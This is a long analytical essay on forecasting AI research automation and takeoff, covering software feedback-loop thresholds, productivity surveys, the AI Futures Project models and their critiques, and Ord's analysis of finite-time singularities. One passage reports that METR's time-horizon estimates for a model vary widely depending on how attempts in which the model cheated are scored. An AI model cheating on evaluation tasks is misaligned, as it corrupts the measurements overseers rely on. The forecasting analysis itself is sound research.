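The last row may exaggerate the difference because estimates of $k$ and of software progress aren't independent. If computation explains less of AI's improvement, software has to explain more. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of computation within families of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same. The effect was 40% smaller for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2, so the estimated rate of software progress was 20 times a year instead of 4. But the condition depends on software's total yearly contribution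 to capability, which differed by only about half. The move from 3 to 10 times a year in the table raises that contribution by a factor of 2.1, and a factor of 1.8 is enough to reverse the conclusion. The tenfold estimate should probably be used with a lower $k$.

The original 6.5 has a related problem because it comes from comparing models built with different algorithms. Models with more computation tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the slope may include some of the gains from software. If so, $k$ is too high and the true threshold is above 15%.

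The figure for AI's contribution is also probably too high. It comes from Anthropic employees' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration. It covers only human work, while research effort also includes computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point. The loop's strength is then about 0.2 in the original calculation and 0.4 with tenfold software progress, both well short of the threshold.

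Research effort may also be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If such computation makes up 5% of research spending and grows a hundredfold in a year while everything else triples, total effort would grow about 3.6-fold. If software still only triples, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold rises to about 18%. But this way of estimating $r$ becomes less reliable once AI begins to change the pace of progress.

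Other errors could make the loop look too weak. The 9% is an average over all 16 points, but the condition depends on how much the latest point adds. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be about 17%, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect has been rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

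They also suggest a way to estimate $u$ without asking people how productive they feel. A company can get more AI research done by using a better model or by running more copies of the current one. Older studies of this trade-off suggest that one ECI point is worth about 15–30% more copies. If companies spend their research money efficiently, $u$ equals this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At 30%, that share would have to exceed half for $u$ to reach the 15% threshold. At 15%, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall just short. If software improved tenfold a year, the required share would be about a quarter at 30% and about half at 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the trade-off estimates come from combining two studies of older models with different tasks.

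The economic loops could matter more than any of this. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of the calculation because they work more slowly, but their equations allow a rough estimate. With the original strength of 0.56, and computation making up two-thirds of research effort, the economic loops would bring the total above 1 if each ECI point led to about 4% more money for chips and the supply of chips grew in proportion. The world economy looks far from meeting these conditions, since executives in a survey of more than 5,000 firms expected AI to raise their output by only 0.8% over three years. A single AI company looks much closer, because such companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors fund most of their spending, and much of their growth may have causes other than better models.

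### What people report about their own work

Much depends on the fourfold figure, so it matters how such estimates are made. Anthropic's came from a Slack poll answered by 130 people. METR (2026) asked more detailed questions of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, but 3 times as fast.

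These answers can both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but nobody would have spent a week on it. METR thinks the gain in value is closer to what matters for AI progress. Replacing the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with a twofold one gives a loop strength of about 0.3, or 0.6 if software improves tenfold a year.

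Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the resulting work in two cases and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

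Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. By these answers, the proportional increase falls from about 54% in the first year to 25% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues' argument that the loop is strengthening depends on each gain in capability helping more than the last. These respondents don't seem to expect that, but few of them would have known what the AI companies planned to release.

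Controlled trials should be more reliable, but they are getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) acknowledged selection problems in its productivity experiments, affecting both which developers take part and which tasks are included. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, along with records of how developers use AI.

### What the companies report

Internal company records show AI taking over research work faster than the survey answers might suggest. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 authors that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite Anthropic's figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

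The 26% measures AI's share of the work, but the loop depends on how much additional progress that work produces. Davidson's formula for partial automation gives a rough estimate. If AI took over 26% of the tasks that people used to do, research output would rise to between 1.35 and 2.5 times its previous level, depending on how many AIs were running. This range happens to include most of METR's survey answers. The gain would be smaller if AI's share grew partly because AI was doing many extra tasks of little value.

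Performance is still uneven. Anthropic tested how well AI chooses the next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. This is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. In Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, AI's ability to handle messy research tasks grew much more slowly. That is consistent with the kind of narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and also with a weak loop.

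An acceleration in AI's benchmark scores can't settle how strong the loop is either. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in capability. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. When they applied it to real models, they found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. AI was then doing very little AI research, so something else must have caused most of the change. Ho and colleagues suggest models that reason at length before answering, although the first of these came out several months later.

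Chan and colleagues conclude that the loop hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it, though they cite Cunningham and colleagues' work for this rather than measuring it independently. They also calculate that if AI took over all the research, software progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, using averages from historical estimates ($\lambda$ of 1.40 and $\beta$ of 1.01). With the same return to research but a more realistic $\lambda$ of 0.6, this would take about three years.

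### The missing numbers

The AI companies already have much of the information that would narrow these ranges. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- The computation used to train each model since 2024, and how much algorithms have improved at different scales.
- Staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers and senior staff from junior.
- Spending on computation for experiments, and on running AI for research, by area and over time.
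- Total research spending each year, with an index of how the prices of chips and labour have changed.
- How well AI systems do on real problems in training language models, for a given amount of money.

To measure the most uncertain factor, $u$, they would like companies to run randomised trials in which researchers work with models of different ability. Most existing studies compare people with and without AI, which measures the total benefit of AI but not the benefit of making it one point better. METR recommends that companies also survey managers, who may judge the value of their team's output more accurately than the team does.

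Some of these figures would reveal trade secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes 14 measures and suggests that companies could report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. One measure is the share of research spending that goes to computation rather than people, which should rise as AI takes over more of the work. An industry total would show whether automation was spreading, but it could hide a single company whose loop had already passed the threshold.

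## The AI Futures models: a fitted trend inside a research-automation loop

Forecasters can use Cunningham and colleagues' condition to check whether AI progress is feeding on itself today, but not to predict dates. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds models that predict dates by extending the trend in METR's time horizon and speeding it up as AI helps more with research.

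### The forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster, explains that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

The dates in the story drew on a separate model. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers with 5% of its computing power. The AI doesn't have to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

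Their simpler method extrapolates the time horizon from 15 minutes, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate, to calculate when AI will reach a horizon long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that horizon at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland put it at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. For the current doubling time they used 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortened the result to account for AI's help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

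The more elaborate method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would need to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and the real job, such as handling huge codebases and working without outside feedback such as ready-made tests. Lifland allowed 6 months for the feedback gap, Jurkovic 3 and FutureSearch 18. At the 2024 pace of progress, their central guesses for all seven gaps add up to about three and a half years for Lifland, under three for Jurkovic and more than six for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had much better data for the time-horizon and cost gaps than for the others.

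This method gave median dates for superhuman coders of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three moved their forecasts later after considering factors outside the models. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz gives the final medians as 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. In the published story, superhuman coders therefore arrive earlier than in any of its forecasters' final medians.

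### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In the time-horizon method, Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 10% to doublings that get longer, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This shortening doesn't include the effect of AI doing research, which the model adds afterwards.

If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

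$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1} = T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

When $d$ is below 1, this sum never exceeds $T/(1-d)$, however many doublings it includes. With $T = 4.5$ months and $d = 0.9$, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table compares this curve with steady doubling. Both start from 15 minutes and leave out any help from AI. A working year has about 2,000 hours.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
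|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's threshold) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's threshold) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland about the threshold changes the forecast date by more than two years with steady doubling, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve, because the later doublings happen so quickly.

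The starting horizon matters just as little. If AI could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need another 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes, which would take more than 13 years at a steady doubling rate. On the accelerating curve with the same $T$ and $d$, AI would still reach an infinite horizon after 45 months, and it would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only about eight months later than if it had started at 15 minutes.

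### Several curves through the same points

The nanosecond example comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), in which a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the equations and code behind the forecast. A Reddit user had put 15 nanoseconds into the simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes slower curves. titotal accepts that an equation can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later, but argues that a curve with such odd behaviour needs strong support. The forecasters had set the 10% shortening without explaining the number or allowing for any uncertainty in it.

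METR's data couldn't provide that support. titotal fitted two curves to the 11 available points, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the forecasters' accelerating curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. In the other, the growth rate rises steadily, so the time horizon grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the forecasters' curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

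The critique then describes six stories about AI progress, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some points. The table shows when AI would reach the two forecasters' thresholds in each story.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
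| Steady growth at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A growth rate that rises steadily | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's steady trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a horizon of ten hours | never | never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of them, and the ten-hour ceiling is arbitrary. The point is that somebody who already expects superhuman coders in 2027, or in 2035, can find a respectable curve that agrees.

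The benchmarks-and-gaps method relied on its data even less. *Timelines Forecast* shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reaches the required score of 1.5 during 2026. To draw it, the forecasters had to guess the highest score AI could ever get, and they guessed about 2. When titotal estimated this ceiling from the data instead, the best fit put it well below 1.5, at a level AI had nearly reached already. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Its code used date ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand, which differed from the curve and from each other.

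### Replies and corrections

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) agree that one can draw many lines through the same data, but they stand by the accelerating curve. They accept that they should have made clear how far they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement, though they still think it reasonable to estimate the ceiling from what METR believed was achievable.

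They answer the nanosecond example by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the doubling time. The difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do, so a much weaker AI would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. With the original inputs, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the criticism that the starting value never matters, but it also makes the forecast depend on knowing exactly where AI is on the curve today, which is determined by two numbers, $T$ and $d$.

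Lifland and Kokotajlo have two arguments for setting $d$ below 1. One is that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, because no task would be too long for it. If it gets there with finite effective compute, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument in their original paper. The original forecast, in a passage that titotal quotes, had expressed more doubt. A horizon depends on AI's absolute success rate, which might keep falling as tasks get longer even for an AI that beats everyone. titotal rejects infinite horizons because a person given an enormous number of years could also accomplish a great deal. Lifland and Kokotajlo now argue that if an AI is allowed as much time as a person is, it gets more time on longer tasks, so its success rate could rise with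 task length or level off above 80%. They think either is more likely than a fall below 80% at some enormous length, but they don't rule that out.

They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. They say an AI that improves at these skills can use them repeatedly within one project. titotal thinks the opposite could be true of language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

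Even if the argument from infinite horizons is right, it shows only that the curve must bend upward eventually, not that doublings are already getting shorter or that each one takes 10% less time rather than 2%. When Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he got a $d$ of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and 0.7 between weeks and years, so no single value fits both. He kept the simple formula with a median $d$ of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly, and gave accelerating growth more weight than before. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they rely on the conceptual arguments more than on the data.

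The critique had its largest confirmed effect on another part of the model. titotal ran the simulation backwards and found that its equations put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6 times normal, as if the AI tools of the time had slowed researchers down. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated between two estimates. The forecasters thought AI had already made research 1.1 times as fast, and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5}$, or 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later.

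The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. After the forecasters made the corrections and a few small improvements of their own, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters had also drawn a widely shared graph from a simplified formula instead of the model, and they later found a bug in that formula too.

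### From coding to research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model, which covers takeoff as well as the date of full coding automation. Its three stages use the same equations. AI first automates coding, then learns to direct research as well as the best people, and finally improves itself once human researchers are unnecessary.

The coding stage ends with the "automated coder". At that point an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to be extremely fast and cheap.

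The time horizon determines how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The model now measures each doubling of the horizon in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of months. If the next doubling takes 0.2 OOMs, the one after takes $0.2d$, and so on. The forecasters choose the horizon that an automated coder needs, and the formula from the earlier model gives the total OOMs required to reach it. With $d = 0.92$, reaching an infinite horizon takes only 12.5 times as many OOMs as the next doubling.

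How soon AI gets that effective compute depends on the supply of chips and on software, which improves according to a version of Jones's equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = Q\,X\,A^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad E = C A$$

As before, $A$ is software and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. $E$ is effective compute and $C$ is the computation available for training. $X$ is the number of experiments the company can run, and $Q$ is its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. If its taste doubles, the company learns as much from one experiment as it used to learn from two.

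The number of experiments comes from the substitution formula, with coding labour $L$ and computation for experiments $K$ as inputs:

$$X = \left[\gamma\,(K^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The powers 0.65 and 0.5 account for the waste in doing many things in parallel, so ten times as many coders help only about as much as making the existing coders three times as fast. The median value of $\rho$ is about −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. This is inside the range that Forethought thought most likely, and it means that coding alone can speed up research only up to a limit. The forecasters were very unsure of that limit, and their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

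AI takes over coding gradually, as rising effective compute lets it do more of the tasks. The tasks that still need humans limit overall coding speed, as in Davidson's model. Once AI can do every coding task, compute for experiments becomes the main bottleneck, and further progress depends largely on $Q$.

To give taste a scale, the forecasters assume that researchers at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, get 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The model moves AI up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and quickly once AI is better than nearly everybody. When AI matches the best human researcher, it can do all of AI research.

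No human researcher has been observed beyond that point on the scale. By this rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The averaging may also undervalue exceptional people, since one researcher with excellent judgement can set the direction for a whole company.

### When taste alone is enough

The model's fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste are enough to keep progress accelerating without better coding or more computation. Let $m$ be the number of doublings of taste that AI gains from one doubling of effective compute. With computation fixed, $Q$ is proportional to $A^m$, so

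$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \;\propto\; A^{\,m-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, which is the condition for the software loop with $m$ in place of $\lambda$. In that loop better software meant more researchers, but here it means researchers with better judgement, which is closer to Good's original argument.

With Lifland's median parameters, $m$ is 0.248 and $\beta$ is 0.315. A tenfold improvement in software raises taste by a factor of 1.77, but research effort would have to rise by a factor of 2.07 to keep software growing at the same rate, so growth slows. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the takeoff model that accompanied *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time. But $m$ exceeds $\beta$ in 38% of the simulations with his parameters, and 17% of the simulations accelerate at least as strongly as the older model.

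The change came mostly from a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures, and assumed that research taste would improve at a similar pace. Nobody had measured AI's research taste directly at the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* experiments now offer some direct evidence, though it could support either outcome. If effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, or 3.7 doublings, the three-month doubling in computing time saved implies an $m$ of around 1.1, while the 14.6-month doubling in final scores implies about 0.2. Lifland's median for $\beta$ lies between them. The experiments show that $m$ depends heavily on what one counts as taste, but eight small research problems can't establish its value at a leading AI company.

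### Five years in the model, two in the forecast

In the median simulation with Lifland's parameters, AI takes five years to go from automated coder to superintelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people, at virtually every cognitive task, is twice their lead over the median professional. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress depends on more chips. Because the supply of chips keeps growing in the model, takeoff can still be fairly quick when better research taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

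The forecasters themselves expect a faster takeoff, with medians for the same period of two years for Lifland and one and a half for Kokotajlo. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff under one year only slightly, from 26% to 30%, but the chance of one under three years from 43% to 60%. He did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because it doesn't let companies switch to kinds of research that need less computation. Accounting for either would shorten takeoff, and he thought these effects outweighed the mistakes he had probably missed.

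These are sensible reasons, but the adjustment is large. It removes three of the five years in the median simulation to account for effects the model has no equations for. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of the automated coder. He also expects disagreements about how to model takeoff to matter more, for now, than evidence about any particular parameter.

However, the forecasters expect full coding automation later than the model predicts. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to 2032 to account for possible data shortages and unknown mistakes. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's date of 2029.

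They also compared the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder with that of the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median parameters and accelerating horizons, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years' difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the rising difficulty of software research, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did including computation for experiments. Changes to other parameters, mostly those for the time horizon, added another. The forecast therefore moved mainly because the group improved its equations, and much less because of AI developments in the meantime.

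### A model without the time horizon

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and built a smaller one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the larger model has 33, and it doesn't use the time horizon at all. It has two equations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\lambda} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{E_{50}}{C A}\right)^{v}}$$

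Here $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computation, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, so when AI does 75% of the tasks, each remaining one gets four times as much human labour. In the second equation, $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

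Kwa chose ranges for the inputs by looking at other models and asking around, and calls them educated guesses:

- In January 2026, AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work of AI research, and software was improving fivefold a year.
- $\beta$ is between 0.3 and 1.
- Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.
- Raising AI's share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

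In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. By 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its current level. Most of that growth comes from computation. Labour has an exponent of only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so even when 99% of research is automated and the remaining tasks get a hundred times as much attention, research becomes only about 2.6 times as fast.

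Several of Kwa's assumptions make his forecast slower than the AI Futures Model's. In his model, AI never automates everything, extra AI work can't compensate at all for unfinished human tasks, and research taste isn't a separate skill. He therefore considers it a model of when AI research becomes automated, not of the takeoff that might follow. His use of the Cobb–Douglas function for labour and computation makes the forecast faster, because that function puts no ceiling on output.

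Kwa concludes that the larger model's results hold up fairly well when one simplifies it. That is some reassurance, but the two models share much of their structure, and he took many of his guesses from the same small literature. His model replaces the time horizon with $v$, which is also hard to measure. His range for $v$ implies that going from 50% to 99% automation takes 3 to 8.4 more OOMs of effective compute. Davidson's plausible range for going from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks was 1 to 8 OOMs. Three years later, with much more data, modellers still don't know how much more compute it takes to get from partial to nearly full automation.

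Kwa dropped the time horizon because he found that it can dominate the larger model. By changing only $d$, the factor by which each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder, he could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The formula $T/(1-d)$ helps explain why. At $d = 0.9$, reaching an infinite horizon takes 10 times as much progress as the next doubling. At 0.96 it takes 25 times as much, and at 1 no finite amount is enough. Kokotajlo got a similar result with his own parameters, where switching to steady doubling delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

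Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026, but he thinks this isn't feasible because the effect he is modelling, AI doing AI research, had barely begun before 2025.

### New forecasts from a failing measurement

In spring 2026 the AI Futures forecasters brought their forecasts forward again. According to AI Productivity (2026), Lifland's median for the automated coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the time horizon's current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. In December, Lifland and Kokotajlo had thought 5.5 to 6 months more likely.

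With $d = 0.92$ and steady growth in effective compute, shortening the doubling time from 5.75 months to 4.25 moves an infinite horizon from about six years away to under four and a half. The new estimate is close to the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used in April 2025, before the forecasters decided that the recent speed-up might not last.

Revising a forecast in response to new data is reasonable, but these measurements are becoming much less reliable. METR gives three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours), depending on how it treats attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes instead of failures gives a longer horizon. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 4.25 months, that is more than a year and a half of progress.

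The forecasters need to measure a far smaller difference. If a doubling now takes 4.25 months, the next will take about ten days less if $d$ is 0.92, and the same time if $d$ is 1. To tell these apart, METR would have to measure the horizon precisely through many doublings, just as its tasks are running out.

Writing longer tasks would help, but each doubling of the horizon calls for tasks twice as long, and METR has to pay skilled people to do them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely given up by 2027, in which case nobody could tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or growing at a steady rate. It also isn't obvious what a very long horizon would mean, because a person on a three-year project gets feedback from managers and colleagues during the work, and a test has to specify how much of that the AI receives.

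Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if someone had measured it carefully every six months. Kwa likewise suggests estimating $f$ and $v$ from repeated trials and from records of how people use AI at work. Such data would be much closer to what the equations describe. But METR's own trials have selection problems, and its surveys record only what respondents believe.

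## What the shape of the equations assumes about explosive growth

The AI Futures Model can reach an infinite time horizon in a finite time, and the usual models of the software loop can likewise reach infinitely efficient software, because each doubling is a fixed percentage easier than the last. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines how much of this result comes from the choice of formula.

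### Speeding up forever without reaching infinity

Ord starts with a more general equation, $dA/dt = f(A)$, where $f$ can be any positive function. A small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, just as a short distance takes a time equal to the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity gives

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If the total is finite, $A$ becomes infinite at $t^*$; otherwise it stays finite at every date. The usual models of the software loop have $f(A) = A^p$. The total is then finite whenever $p$ is above 1, so in these models all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

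With $f(A) = A \log A$, growth is also faster than exponential, but $A$ stays finite at every finite time. The logarithm of $A$ doubles at regular intervals, so if $A$ rises from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 after the next, then 100 million, then $10^{16}$. The doubling times of $A$ shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit.

Ord suggests that AI research might follow such an equation because AI researchers could learn a little from one another. If there are $A$ of them and each one's contribution rises with $\log A$, total progress is proportional to $A \log A$. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids an infinity. But Ord admits that the range of such equations is narrow. Even $A(\log A)^2$ gives a singularity, while a little duplicated effort or rising difficulty could stop growth from accelerating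 at all. If improvements took effect instantly, he would treat the whole possibility as a minor point.

### One pass at a time

In the equations so far, better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to find an improvement, test it, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

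A continuous equation describes feedback well enough when each pass through the loop is short. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. But a pass through AI research can take months, so a continuous equation may describe it less well.

Suppose $f(A) = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If AI instead improves once per unit of time, adding $f(A)$ each time, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, over 3 million and then over 10 trillion, but it is finite at every date. The same is true of any formula if each improvement takes at least some minimum time, because only a limited number of improvements fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

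A singularity becomes possible if the passes keep getting shorter. If each pass takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The table shows the total time for different numbers of passes when the first takes 26 weeks.

| Passes completed | Every pass takes 26 weeks | Each pass takes half as long as the last | Halving, but never below one week |
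|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 5 | 130 weeks | 50.4 weeks | 50.4 weeks |
| 10 | 260 weeks | 51.9 weeks | 55.4 weeks |
| 100 | 2,600 weeks | 52 weeks | 145 weeks |
| Infinitely many | never | 52 weeks | never |

The last two columns are identical for the first five passes, so anyone watching during that year couldn't tell which process was under way.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a definite date only if the lengths of all the passes add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the passes accumulate. Adding the same small amount in each pass is enough for a singularity if each pass takes half as long as the one before. But if the lengths shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no singularity even when every pass multiplies $A$ by $2^A$.

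A doubling time can fall towards zero because passes through the feedback loop get shorter, or because each pass achieves more in the same time. Only shorter passes can produce a singularity, but the usual models can't separate the two cases because they contain only doubling times. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that passes can become arbitrarily short, so he expects any growth faster than exponential to stay finite. The case he treats as a narrow exception would then be the normal one.

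### Waiting for the next model

Training is the most obvious step that takes time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays would limit the loop.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a delay to Jones's equation by making the number of AI researchers depend on the software of some months earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. As an illustration, they use the averages from Chan and colleagues, which put the return to research at about 1.39, and an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, software becomes infinite after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the exponent of the software level eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, much as it does under $A \log A$. A millionfold improvement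 would then become a trillionfold one in about half a year, so growth is still explosive even though software never becomes infinite.

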